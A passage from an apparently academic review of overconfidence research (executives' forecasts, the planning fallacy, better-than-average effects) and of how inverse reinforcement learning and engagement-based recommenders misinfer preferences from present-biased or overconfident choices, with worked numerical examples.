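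The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same return, so a single crash could prove hundreds of them wrong at once, and the period included the crash of 2008. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this, and the shortfall is still far too large to be due to chance. Even in the calm years from mid-2003 to late 2006, only 59 per cent of the ranges contained the actual return. Inoue, Kato and Yamasaki repeated the analysis with Japanese chief executives and also arrived at 36.3 per cent. Only 5 to 8 per cent of executives responded to the American surveys, although Ben-David and colleagues found no sign that overprecise executives were more likely to reply.

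Executives who were overprecise about the market were also overprecise about their own firms' projects, and their firms tended to invest and borrow more. Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overprecision caused these decisions.

### The planning fallacy

People also tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have run late. Psychologists call this the *planning fallacy*. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. Among the 33 who had finished by the time the records ended, the average prediction was 33.9 days and the average time taken was 55.5 days. Of all the students, 30 per cent met their own prediction. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could,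 and fewer than half had finished by that date.

The predictions were still informative. Students who expected to take longer did take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

A second study covered everyday tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For university work, students predicted 5.8 days on average and took 10.7. They were 74 per cent sure of meeting their predictions, but only 37 per cent did. Telling some of them that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so they probably weren't just trying to look efficient. *Backward planning*, a later paper on ways to reduce the bias, cites similar findings for many personal, academic and work tasks.

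When students thought aloud while making a prediction, 71 per cent of their thoughts were about how they would do the task and only 1 per cent were about past problems. Buehler and colleagues therefore tried directing other students' attention to the past. These students had a week or two to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those given no instructions about the past predicted that they would finish in 5.5 days on average, but took 6.8. A second group recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which barely helped. A third group also described how the new assignment could follow the usual pattern, and the bias disappeared only in this group. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Their individual predictions still missed by about two days in one direction or the other, as the other groups' did.

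These students almost certainly misjudged when they would do the work, since it took only an hour and they were a day late. In the study of everyday tasks, students with a deadline for their university work had an average of 12.9 days to do it. On average, they expected to finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. A naive present-biased agent would behave in much the same way, planning to finish early and then putting the work off. Some of the planning fallacy may therefore be overconfidence about one's own self-control, but we can't tell how much from these experiments.

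### How most people can rationally rate themselves above average

The best-known evidence of overplacement is that most people rate themselves above average. In 1981 Ola Svenson reported that 82.5 per cent of American participants put themselves in the top 30 per cent of drivers. Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, showed that most people can rate themselves above average without being overconfident, even though only half of a group can be in its top half.

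In a hypothetical group of 300 drivers, 100 have low skill, 100 medium and 100 high. In a year, a low-skilled driver has an accident with probability 4/5, a medium-skilled driver with probability 2/5, and a high-skilled driver never. The drivers know these figures but not their own skill. After a year, 180 drivers have had no accident, of whom 20 are low-skilled, 60 medium-skilled and 100 high-skilled. Each of the 180 can work out from these numbers that they have a 56 per cent chance of being in the top third. If asked, these drivers, who make up 60 per cent of the group, will say they are better than average, and all of them will have reasoned correctly.

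This is possible because thinking that one is probably above average is different from being sure of it. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, give a rule for how far it can go. Suppose that a fraction x of a group believe they have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y. If their beliefs are rational, then on average at least q × x of the whole group must really be in the top y, so

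q × x ≤ y

Almost everyone can rationally claim to be "above average" if that means only a slightly better than even chance of being in the top half. But at most 60 per cent can rationally believe that they have at least an even chance of being in the top 30 per cent. In Svenson's study, 82.5 per cent of drivers placed themselves in that group. This is well over the limit if they meant that they had at least an even chance of being in it, but Svenson didn't ask how sure they were.

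### Tests that allow for rational beliefs

Benoît and colleagues designed experiments that could detect overplacement under this stricter standard. In the first, 129 people who were about to take an easy quiz of maths and logic puzzles could bet $10 on their rank or on drawing a blue chip from a bag. When half the chips were blue, 74 per cent preferred to bet on being in the top half. Any percentage up to 100 would have been consistent with the rule, although this result would usually be read as overconfidence. When the share of blue chips was raised to 60 per cent, more than a fifth of these people switched to the bag, so many of them were far from certain of being in the top half. When the choice was between betting on being in the top 30 per cent and an even chance from the bag, 52 per cent bet on themselves, which is also within the rule's limit of 60 per cent for that bet.

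In a 2009 version of the paper, Benoît and colleagues concluded that the experiment showed no overconfidence. They changed their minds after comparing the bets with the results. If the bettors' beliefs were rational, at least half of those who bet on being in the top 30 per cent should have finished there. Only 33 per cent did, and the chance of a shortfall that large among rational people was below 1 per cent.

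In their second, simpler experiment, they asked 74 students to estimate their probability of finishing in the top half on a similar quiz. Since half of them would, rational answers should have averaged 50 per cent, or just under 52 after allowing for rounding, but the average was 67 per cent. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71 per cent chance, and 71 per cent of them succeeded. The error was concentrated among those who had answered three or four correctly, who gave themselves nearly the same chance although only about 40 per cent succeeded.

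In *True overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked people to give a probability for each position they might hold in the population. They too concluded that rational information processing could not explain the better-than-average effect. In *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) tested the rational explanation on data from 1,016 people. Later researchers describe the 2013 version as rejecting that explanation for truckers. On a numeracy test, 95 per cent of those who scored in the bottom fifth had placed themselves in the middle fifth or higher.

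Genuine overplacement therefore exists, at least on some easy tasks, but it is less general than surveys of drivers suggest. Benoît and colleagues count two other experiments that could have detected it but did not, one of them Moore and Healy's. They also acknowledge that people in their own experiments may enjoy betting on themselves, and someone who does would choose the same bets as someone who overrates herself. In the second experiment, overstating one's chance by 30 percentage points cost less than 54 cents on average. The 2015 published version therefore rules out only rational people "who care only about money".

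### Why feedback does not always help

Quizzes are also unfamiliar, and people might learn to judge themselves better at something they do every day. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers at a chain of food and drink shops, who competed for bonuses every quarter and then received a ranking of all the managers. In late 2015, 239 managers predicted which fifth of the next ranking they would be in, with a prize of about $22 for a correct prediction. Of the predictions that the researchers could compare with the results, 47 per cent were too high and 17 per cent too low.

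Rational managers with the right private information could still have produced those errors, so Huffman and colleagues used the company's records of each manager's previous eight quarters to work out what that manager should have predicted. Only 77 managers had long enough records. Of these, 31 per cent predicted the result their record justified, 48 per cent a better one and 21 per cent a worse one. Years of rankings should have corrected optimists who had simply started the job with good reasons for high hopes, but managers with more than two years' experience were right 35 per cent of the time, and newer managers 36 per cent.

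Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Huffman and colleagues offered the managers a small payment for recalling their rank in a tournament whose results they had received about two months earlier. The top performers remembered accurately, but the others made large errors, mostly in their own favour. Those who misremembered in this way were particularly likely to make overconfident predictions. This correlation doesn't prove that the memories caused the predictions, since a wish to think well of oneself could distort both.

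Fernbach and Walters (2021) found a similar link in three studies of about 900 investors, who remembered their past returns as better than they were. In a working paper on memory and beliefs, Conlon cites further examples, including Gödker and colleagues (2024) on stock market returns and Sial and colleagues (2023) on how well people foresee their own self-control problems.

### What an observer can assume about a person's beliefs

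If an observer knows nothing else about Maya, overprecision is the safest of the three errors to assume, because it appeared on both easy and hard quizzes and among professionals forecasting in their own field. Its size is much less certain, because it depends on how much she knows about the subject and how the researcher asks the question.

To predict overestimation and overplacement, the observer first needs to know whether the task is harder or easier than Maya expected. If it is harder, she will probably overestimate how well she does and may still think that others do better. If it is easier, she is more likely to overplace herself. In either case, a single "overconfidence" setting that raised all her beliefs about herself would get either overestimation or overplacement wrong. For projects with a distant deadline or none, the observer can expect her to finish later than she predicts.

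As with present bias, correcting everyone by the average amount would make some errors worse, because a fifth of the managers with long records were underconfident. But an observer can learn something about an individual from repeated forecasts. Among executives who answered Ben-David and colleagues' survey again at least a year later, the correlation between the two measures of overprecision was 0.53.

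All of these measurements compare what people believe with what is true, and in nearly all of them the researchers asked people what they believed. An observer who sees only Maya's choices has no stated belief to compare with the truth. Benoît and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices in their first experiment, but to do so they had to assume that everyone wanted the $10 and nothing else.

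## How time-inconsistent choices are misread by a model that assumes consistency

An observer who sees only a person's choices has to assume how that person weighs the future. Most IRL algorithms assume exponential discounting, so if the person reverses a plan, the observer has to explain the reversal as random noise or as a sign of what the person wants. We can work out by hand how wrong the result can be in the gym example from the section on hyperbolic discounting.

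### The gym example in reverse

An agent gets a utility of −1 from buying a membership, −16 from exercising, and 0 from going home. Exercising also brings a benefit of 30 one step later. Suppose an observer knows all of these numbers except the benefit, b, and assumes that the agent is consistent and does not discount.

The naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. Exercising is worth b − 16 to a consistent agent who has already paid, so the observer concludes that b is at most 16. But a consistent agent who was going to go home would not have bought the membership, since buying it would only lose 1. No value of b explains both choices, so to account for the purchase, the observer has to conclude that the agent does not mind paying, or even likes owning a membership.

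The sophisticated agent never buys. Buying and exercising is worth b − 17 to a consistent agent, so the observer concludes that b is at most 17. This behaviour doesn't look odd, because someone who cared little about fitness wouldn't buy either.

If the observer used the true benefit of 30, its method would give the whole plan a value of +13. An assistant who knew this would help the agent get to the gym, while one who believed either estimate would help it stay home.

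Allowing for exponential discounting doesn't fix the problem. If γ is below about 0.59 per step, a consistent agent with b = 30 also goes straight home, so the observer could explain the sophisticated agent's behaviour and still infer the right benefit. But they would have to conclude that the agent was too impatient ever to want the plan, when in fact the agent would pay for a contract that held it to the plan, which no consistent agent would do. No value of γ explains the naive agent's behaviour, because no consistent agent buys a membership it won't use.

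### What noise changes

An observer who assumes noisy rationality no longer has to explain every purchase. Suppose the agents choose by the Boltzmann formula with α = 1, using their own hyperbolic valuations, and the observer knows α.

Once the sophisticated agent has a membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it exercises 27 per cent of the time. It also values buying the membership at −1, because it expects to go home afterwards, so it buys 27 per cent of the time. The observer looks for a consistent agent that would buy and exercise at the same rates. A consistent agent exercises 27 per cent of the time if b − 16 = −1, which gives b = 15. That agent also values buying at −1, so the model matches both of the sophisticated agent's rates exactly.

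Noise has therefore turned a loose upper limit of 17 into a precise estimate of 15, which is half the true value. The agent gives a weight of one half to a reward one step away, and the observer has mistaken this discount for a smaller reward. A thousand more visits will only make the observer more confident in 15, and none of the observer's predictions will ever look wrong.

The naive agent's inconsistency is easier to detect. The agent buys 73 per cent of the time, because it expects the plan to be worth +1, but then exercises only 27 per cent of the time. The observer's best estimate is b = 16.7, which predicts that the agent buys 43 per cent of the time and then exercises 68 per cent of the time. A careful observer would notice how far off both predictions are. Estimating α as well, which is the natural response, makes the inference worse. The fit improves as α falls, but the inferred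 benefit also falls. At α = 0.1 the best estimate is b = 6. With that much noise, the model can explain the purchases as mistakes, but it can explain why the agent skips exercise so regularly only by inferring a strong dislike of it.

An observer who knew the sophisticated agent's discount function could solve −16 + b/2 = −1 and find that the benefit b is 30, but only if they already knew that the disutility of exercising is 16. An agent for whom exercising had a disutility of 1 and no benefit would also value it at −1 and behave identically. If both agents became consistent, the first would join the gym and the second would stay at home.

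Skalse and Abate prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that, in nearly every environment where episodes end after a limited number of steps, any reward function has a counterpart that produces exactly the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the agent's weight on the next step happens to equal the exponential discount factor γ. So even with unlimited data and the right discount function, an observer may not be able to work out what a person would do if they were consistent. The observer would learn more from a different kind of observation, such as whether the person pays for a contract that commits them to exercise.

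### The donut and the kale smoothie

The gym agent has one reward function and weighs it inconsistently over time. Psychologists often describe temptation instead as a conflict between a fast, impulsive "system 1" and a slow, deliberate "system 2". In *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2*, Peysakhovich turned this idea into a planner and tested what IRL infers from its behaviour. The planner represents a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie.

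The model of the person has two reward functions. System 1 assigns 1 to the donut and 0 to the smoothie, while system 2 assigns −1 to the donut and 1 to the smoothie. The person chooses the option with the highest system 2 reward after subtracting a penalty for self-control, which is ψ times the system 1 reward they give up. When both snacks are available, the donut scores −1 and the smoothie scores 1 − ψ, so the person eats the donut if ψ is above 2.

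Now suppose they choose today what to eat tomorrow. System 1 discounts by 0.6 per step and system 2 by 0.99. The donut is worth −0.99 and the smoothie 0.99 − 0.6ψ, so they choose the smoothie unless ψ is above 3.3. Anyone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow. This is a preference reversal, even though each system discounts exponentially.

In the experiment, the person walks around a grid that has the donut on one square and the smoothie on another, and the walk ends when they reach either. Peysakhovich set ψ at 5, which makes the donut very hard to resist at close range. The person prefers the smoothie to an equally distant donut only when both are at least two steps away. They therefore go around the donut on the way to the smoothie rather than right past it.

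Peysakhovich simulated two versions of the person, which differ in how they calculate system 1's loss from using self-control for each step away from the donut. The *naive* version assumes the person will give in to temptation from the next step on. The *sophisticated* version uses what the person will really do, so if they are going to resist tomorrow anyway, resisting today adds no loss. The naive version stays very far from the donut, and the sophisticated version passes exactly one step away from it.

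For each version, Peysakhovich simulated 50 walks from each possible starting square, with very little noise (α = 100), and fitted three models to them. One assumed a rational planner with a single reward function and exponential discounting. The other two assumed the naive and the sophisticated dual-system planner. All three used the true discount rates, so their mistakes could not come from a shortage of data or a wrong γ.

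Under the rational model, both versions of the person appear to want donuts. When a walk starts close to the donut, the person eats it, and a rational planner would do so only if the donut had a positive reward. An assistant relying on this model would offer the person a donut, even though they would be better off with nothing by system 2's rewards.

The correctly specified dual-system models recovered the true preferences, in which only system 1 favours donuts. When Peysakhovich fitted the sophisticated model to the naive walks, it still got the order of preferences right, but the naive model fitted to the sophisticated walks was as wrong as the rational one. So an observer who knows that someone has trouble with self-control may also need to know how that person anticipates their own later choices. Peysakhovich treats this as an open empirical question.

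These results come from one small grid, so there is little reason to expect the sophisticated model to be the safer choice elsewhere. The experiment also assumes that system 2's rewards, rather than the other system's, are what the person really wants, and no amount of data about where the person walks could confirm that.

### When the wrong model predicts better

The observer predicts the sophisticated gym agent's behaviour perfectly but is wrong about what the agent wants. A badly wrong model can even predict behaviour better than one that is nearly right (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017).

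Suppose Maya spends 99 days on dull revision to pass an exam on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys revising predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. An observer who knows that she wants to pass could be right every day, but has to predict a long plan in detail. If they misjudge two days, they are right on only 98, and a learning algorithm that selects for accuracy will prefer the theory that she enjoys revising. But if her circumstances changed, for example because the university offered her a way to qualify without the exam, the first observer would wrongly expect her to keep revising.

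A more detailed record might show the difference between someone revising for an exam, who will skip the chapters that aren't on the syllabus, and someone revising for fun, who may not. Steinhardt and Evans think this is a reasonable objection, but a historical example makes them doubt it. Linguists know that sentences have a tree-like structure, yet language models built on that structure did worse than models that treated a sentence as a plain sequence of words. The structure mattered only in uncommon sentences, so modelling it correctly did little for average accuracy. Long-term goals may likewise matter for only a few of the choices an observer sees.

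They also simulated what an observer learns from a procrastinator. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing it has a utility of −1 for her, and the reward for finishing shrinks very slightly each day. A perfectly consistent person would either write the paper on the first day or never write it. Alice waits until the last possible day. An observer who assumes she is noisily rational, but doesn't know the noise parameter α, is very confident after six days that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she then writes it, the observer attributes the whole sequence to noise instead of realising that she cared about it all along, and their estimate of the reward returns to roughly where it started. A second observer, who allows that Alice may discount hyperbolically, never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

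More data of the usual kind would not help the first observer much. Seeing a reversal requires following one person over time, but internet companies have far more short snapshots of many different people. Even their long records of individuals leave out most of what happens offline. A company may know that a student read course notes every evening, but not that she achieved her goal of passing the exam and got an internship because of it.

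Even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation is not always enough to infer what they value. Steinhardt and Evans extend the earlier example of the regretful smoker to Bob, who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is sure he would relapse. They argue that people who still doubt that Bob values smoking do so because of what they know about addiction, which an algorithm cannot learn from his choices.

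### Clicks and viewing time as present-biased choices

Recommender systems make this kind of inference when they choose what to show someone next. They treat clicks, likes and viewing time as evidence of what people want, but most of these signals record decisions about the next few seconds or minutes.

Suppose one more video at midnight gives Maya 1 unit of pleasure immediately and 1.5 units of discomfort from tiredness the next day. With a present bias β of 0.6 and δ = 1, the video is worth 1 − 0.6 × 1.5 = +0.1 to her at midnight, so she watches it. At noon, both the pleasure and the tiredness are in the future, so the video is worth 0.6 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.3 and she plans to go to bed instead. The platform has no record of this plan, only of what she did at midnight.

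Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled what happens when a platform relies on such data. Their model also has an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2, and it takes system 2's preferences to be the user's real ones. While the user is still interested, each video is worth v, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each video, the user remains interested with probability q. Once they have lost interest they gain nothing more, but after each video there is a probability p that system 1 carries them into the next one before they can decide to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. On average,

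session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Both q and p make sessions longer, but q raises the value to the user and p lowers it. With v = 2 and W = 1, the results for four different feeds are:

| Feed | q | p | Session length (videos) | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
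| More moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.9 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |

A platform testing the second and third feeds would see each raise average session length from 10 videos to 14, although one makes the user better off by 4 and the other makes the user worse off by 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only p, the feed with the longest sessions is always worth nothing to the user. The platform sees engagement climb steadily as p rises to that level, but if p rises any further, the user foresees that a visit will do more harm than good and suddenly stops coming.

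In the model, the platform cares only about its users' welfare, but it harms them because it assumes that they watch what they want to watch. This harm isn't inevitable. If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, a little more moreishness helps users. And if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the harmful case to a host who keeps refilling a bowl of crisps, and the harmless one to a host who keeps refilling the salad.

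To find out which situation applies, platforms could survey users after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

### Engagement compared with what users say they want

Several companies and research groups have compared engagement with people's own reports. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), 806 Twitter users rated the first ten tweets picked for them by the site's engagement-based algorithm and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. But when Milli and colleagues asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations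 higher than the chronological ones. For political tweets, they preferred the chronological list by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's clearest failure was therefore with political tweets, which tended to be angry, rather than with tweets in general.

Facebook's short videos show a similar gap. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes surveys that asked randomly chosen viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb classed a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3 per cent of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2 per cent. In a test on more than 10 million users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4 per cent and total engagement by 5.2 per cent. Because engagement rose along with ratings, the change looks more like an increase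 in quality than a reduction in moreishness, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms.

Behaviour seems to be a better guide to broad topics than to individual videos. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Instagram and Facebook that infers people's interests from their activity and shows them the list in plain words. In 7,261 ratings by 393 users, people judged about 88.5 per cent of the listed interests accurate. The list included only the highest-ranked interests left after the system had dropped those with little evidence, so its unfiltered inferences were probably less accurate. Someone can also agree that reality TV is one of their interests and still want to see less of it. The system lets users remove an interest from the list, and later viewing does not put it back, so if Maya removes one at noon, what she watches at midnight won't restore it.

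Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who used social media for news. Participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The final sample had only 20 people and deliberately excluded anyone without this gap, so the study is better evidence of how people explain the gap than of how common it is. Participants mostly blamed the ranking algorithm, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality.

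Present bias is only one possible cause of these gaps. As *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) points out, viewing time also depends on a video's length, so a dull three-minute video can collect more of it than an excellent ten-second one. Survey answers are also an imperfect standard, because few people give them and those who do may be unusual. On the video platform in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), the satisfaction question appeared in only about 0.5 per cent of views, since asking more often would annoy people. To isolate present bias, researchers would have to let the same people choose their videos a day ahead and again on the spot, as Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger did with tedious tasks. None of these comparisons did that, so they can't be used to work out how much of the gap is due to present bias.

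Users who know their weaknesses can try to correct the algorithm by refusing to open tempting content. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, worked out when this is worth doing. In the model, users decide deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. Suppose a tempting video keeps Maya watching for 10 minutes on average and a useful one for 4, and she always opens the useful ones. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will keep offering her the tempting ones until she opens fewer than 40 per cent of them.

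A user who refuses a video gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Shirali shows that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and that the rest end up with whatever the algorithm favours. The users in this model discount exponentially. A present-biased user would be even less willing to give up the immediate enjoyment, despite having the most to gain from steering the algorithm. Adding a click that brings users no benefit but shows they are not interested lets them steer without looking nearly as far ahead, because they don't have to give up the video.

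## How overconfident choices are misread by a model that assumes accurate beliefs

An observer who knows exactly how Maya weighs the future can still misread her, because her choices also depend on what she expects to happen. Most methods assume that her expectations are accurate. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. The assumption is convenient because the observer can measure how the world behaves and treat Maya's beliefs as known. But if she is overconfident, the observer will mistake the effects of her beliefs for preferences.

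### Belief multiplied by value

Suppose Maya can stay where she is, which is worth 0 to her, or take a shortcut across some ice. Getting across is worth 2, but she has a 20 per cent chance of falling into a hole instead and losing 10. The shortcut is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 on average, so with accurate beliefs she would stay.

Maya, however, is too sure that the likeliest outcome will happen. Suppose she squares both probabilities and rescales them so that they add up to one:

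believed chance of falling = 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.04 / 0.68, or about 6 per cent

The shortcut now seems to be worth about 0.94 × 2 − 0.06 × 10 = +1.3, and she takes it.

An observer knows the reward of 2 and the true odds, but not how bad the fall would be. Assuming that Maya's beliefs are accurate, the observer reasons that she would go only if 0.8 × 2 were at least 0.2 times the loss, and concludes that the loss is at most 8, when it is actually larger. A second observer knows that she squares the probabilities, so 0.64 × 2 must be at least 0.04 times the loss. This observer concludes that the loss is at most 32, which is correct but not very informative.

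As in the gym example, noise makes the first observer's answer more precise but less accurate. If Maya chooses by the Boltzmann formula with α = 1, she takes the shortcut 78 per cent of the time. An observer who knows α and assumes accurate beliefs estimates the loss at about 1.5, the value that would make the shortcut worth +1.3 at the true odds. An assistant using this estimate would send her across the ice every time, leaving her worse off by an average of 0.4 per trip.

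Maya's choice depends only on each outcome's value multiplied by the probability she assigns to it. The risk of falling lowers the shortcut's value by about 0.59, which is 0.059 × 10 but also roughly 0.2 × 2.9. The chance of getting across raises it by 1.88, which is 0.94 × 2 but also 0.8 × 2.35. Someone with accurate beliefs who valued the crossing at 2.35 and the fall at about −2.9 would therefore take the shortcut as often as Maya does, so observing more trips would not distinguish the two.

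Maya's choices in other gambles might reveal the true loss. Squaring the odds leaves an even chance unchanged, so if she had a 50 per cent risk of falling into the same hole, she would cross only for a reward above 10. The observer could infer the loss from that threshold and then work out what she believes about the shortcut. But the observer would have to know in advance that she judges even chances correctly.

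The observer may instead be the one who is wrong about the odds. If the ice is as safe as Maya thinks, an observer who puts the risk at 20 per cent will underestimate the loss in the same way. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related case, in which a system learns from people's comparisons while using an inaccurate model of the world. According to the paper, this inaccuracy adds an error to the estimated rewards on top of the usual error from limited data.

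### Sharpened and optimistic probabilities

Squaring is one case of a general formula that *Human irrationality* uses for the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their power over random events. If P(s′) is the true probability that an action leads to state s′, the person acts on

P_n(s′) = P(s′)^n / sum of P(s″)^n over all possible next states s″

When n = 1, the person's beliefs are accurate. Values above 1 sharpen the probabilities, so that likely outcomes seem more likely than they are, and values between 0 and 1 flatten them. A person with a very large n treats the most likely outcome as certain.

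In the shortcut example, an observer who assumes a particular n will conclude that the loss is at most 2 × 4^n, which is 8 for n = 1, 16 for n = 1.5 and 32 for n = 2. So an observer who knows that Maya sharpens probabilities, but underestimates by how much, may still infer a limit above the true loss of 10. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength also often led to much better inferences than assuming noisy rationality, which could be worse than ignoring the person's behaviour.

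The second formula represents optimism:

P_ω(s′) is proportional to P(s′) × exp(ω × (r + γV(s′)))

Here r is the immediate reward and V(s′) is the value of everything the person expects to follow from s′. A positive ω makes good outcomes seem more likely to the person than they are, and a negative ω does the same for bad outcomes.

With ω = 0.116, Maya would again put her chance of falling at about 6 per cent, but the observer could infer much less from her choice because an optimist's beliefs depend on what is at stake. If the loss from falling were 100 instead of 10, she would put the chance at about one in 550,000. With this ω she takes the shortcut however terrible the fall would be, so the observer cannot infer any upper limit on the loss from her choice. It is hard to believe that anyone is optimistic in this way about every danger. Still, two observers who agreed that Maya thought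 the risk was 6 per cent would draw different conclusions from her choice if they disagreed about why she thought so.

Sharpening and optimism can also lead to opposite choices. Suppose Maya has a 20 per cent chance of winning 10 and an 80 per cent chance of losing 2, which is worth 0.4 on average. If she squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, she thinks she has a 6 per cent chance of winning and refuses. An observer who assumes her beliefs are accurate infers that she values the prize at no more than 8. If she is the optimist with ω = 0.116, she thinks her chance is about even and accepts. Sharpening resembles overprecision and optimism resembles overestimation, so an observer who knew only that she was "overconfident" would not know in which direction to correct the inferred value.

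When the observer knows the exact bias, overconfidence can make a person's preferences easier to infer. In one simulation from *Human irrationality*, a walker on slippery ice stands near a hole, with two rewards in different directions whose sizes the observer doesn't know. A rational walker first backs away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer learns nothing about the rewards from that step. A very optimistic walker risks the hole and heads straight for the larger reward.

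Assuming accurate beliefs doesn't always do much harm. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated an overconfident agent that took short routes past dangerous squares because it underestimated its chance of slipping. They then inferred its rewards with a model that assumed accurate beliefs and nearly perfect planning. Planning optimally with those inferred rewards would have obtained 97.5 per cent of the maximum true reward, compared with 98.1 per cent when the simulated agent was unbiased. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality often works in their tasks because the agent still ends up at the best location, and knowing that location is most of what a planner needs to score well. In the shortcut example, however, the observer needs to know how bad the danger is, and an overconfident person's route is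 poor evidence of that.

### The student who starts early and still misses the deadline

People also misjudge how long tasks take. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes noisy rationality can't tell whether the student wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

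The competing explanations can look similar, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a student has a 30 per cent chance of meeting the deadline by working only in the daytime, and a 90 per cent chance by working in the evenings too. The student values the rest lost by working evenings at 2 units, and at first works only in the daytime. An observer who assumes the student's beliefs are accurate would infer that the gain of 60 percentage points is worth less than 2 units to the student, so meeting the deadline must be worth less than about 3.3.

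This is correct if the student is fairly indifferent and values the deadline at 3. But a student who values it at 5 might think that daytime work alone gives a 90 per cent chance of meeting it, which evening work would raise to 100. The evenings then seem to bring a benefit of only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the student skips them. A third student might also value the deadline at 5 and know the true odds, but have a present bias β of 0.6. Because the lost rest is immediate and the benefit comes later, the evenings seem to bring only 0.6 × 0.6 × 5 = 1.8, and this student skips them too. All three students have a 70 per cent chance of missing the deadline if they keep skipping evening work.

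If the student worked frantically in the last week, that would be evidence against indifference. It would do little to show whether the student had misjudged the work or was present-biased, because a student might rush after discovering how much work is left or because they can no longer put it off. The observer would learn more by telling the student how long similar papers usually take. A student who had misjudged the work would start working in the evenings, while a present-biased student would already know this and would benefit more from an enforced earlier deadline.

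Accounting for one bias can make the inference worse if the other bias caused the behaviour. Shah and colleagues point out that an observer who attributes the student's behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. An assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

### Learning beliefs where the goal is known

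Behaviour provides far too little information for an observer to determine both a person's beliefs and their rewards. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, 10 numbers fully describe a person's behaviour. Rawat and Rust count 211 numbers needed to describe the discounting, rewards and beliefs behind it, 200 of them for beliefs.

One solution is to study people whose goal is clear. Rawat and Rust cite work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win the game. By fixing the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the researchers could infer from where players served how they thought each direction affected their chances. Even then, the researchers had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

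Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a method for inferring rewards. They assume that people choose by the noisily rational formula, but calculate values using the rules they believe the world follows. The method has two stages:

1. Watch the person do several tasks with known rewards, and find the rules under which their actions would have been most likely.
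2. Watch the person do a new task, and infer its rewards on the assumption that they still believe in those rules.

The first stage needs more than one task, and the tasks need different targets. If a person always walks towards the same target, the observer can explain anything they do by assuming they believe every step leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues also sometimes considered only beliefs that resembled the real rules.

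One experiment used simulated people who had badly mistaken ideas about how their actions would move them around a grid. Standard IRL, which assumes accurate beliefs, failed to learn their rewards, while the two-stage method learned them accurately. A third method, which tried to infer beliefs and rewards at the same time without any tasks where the reward was known, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

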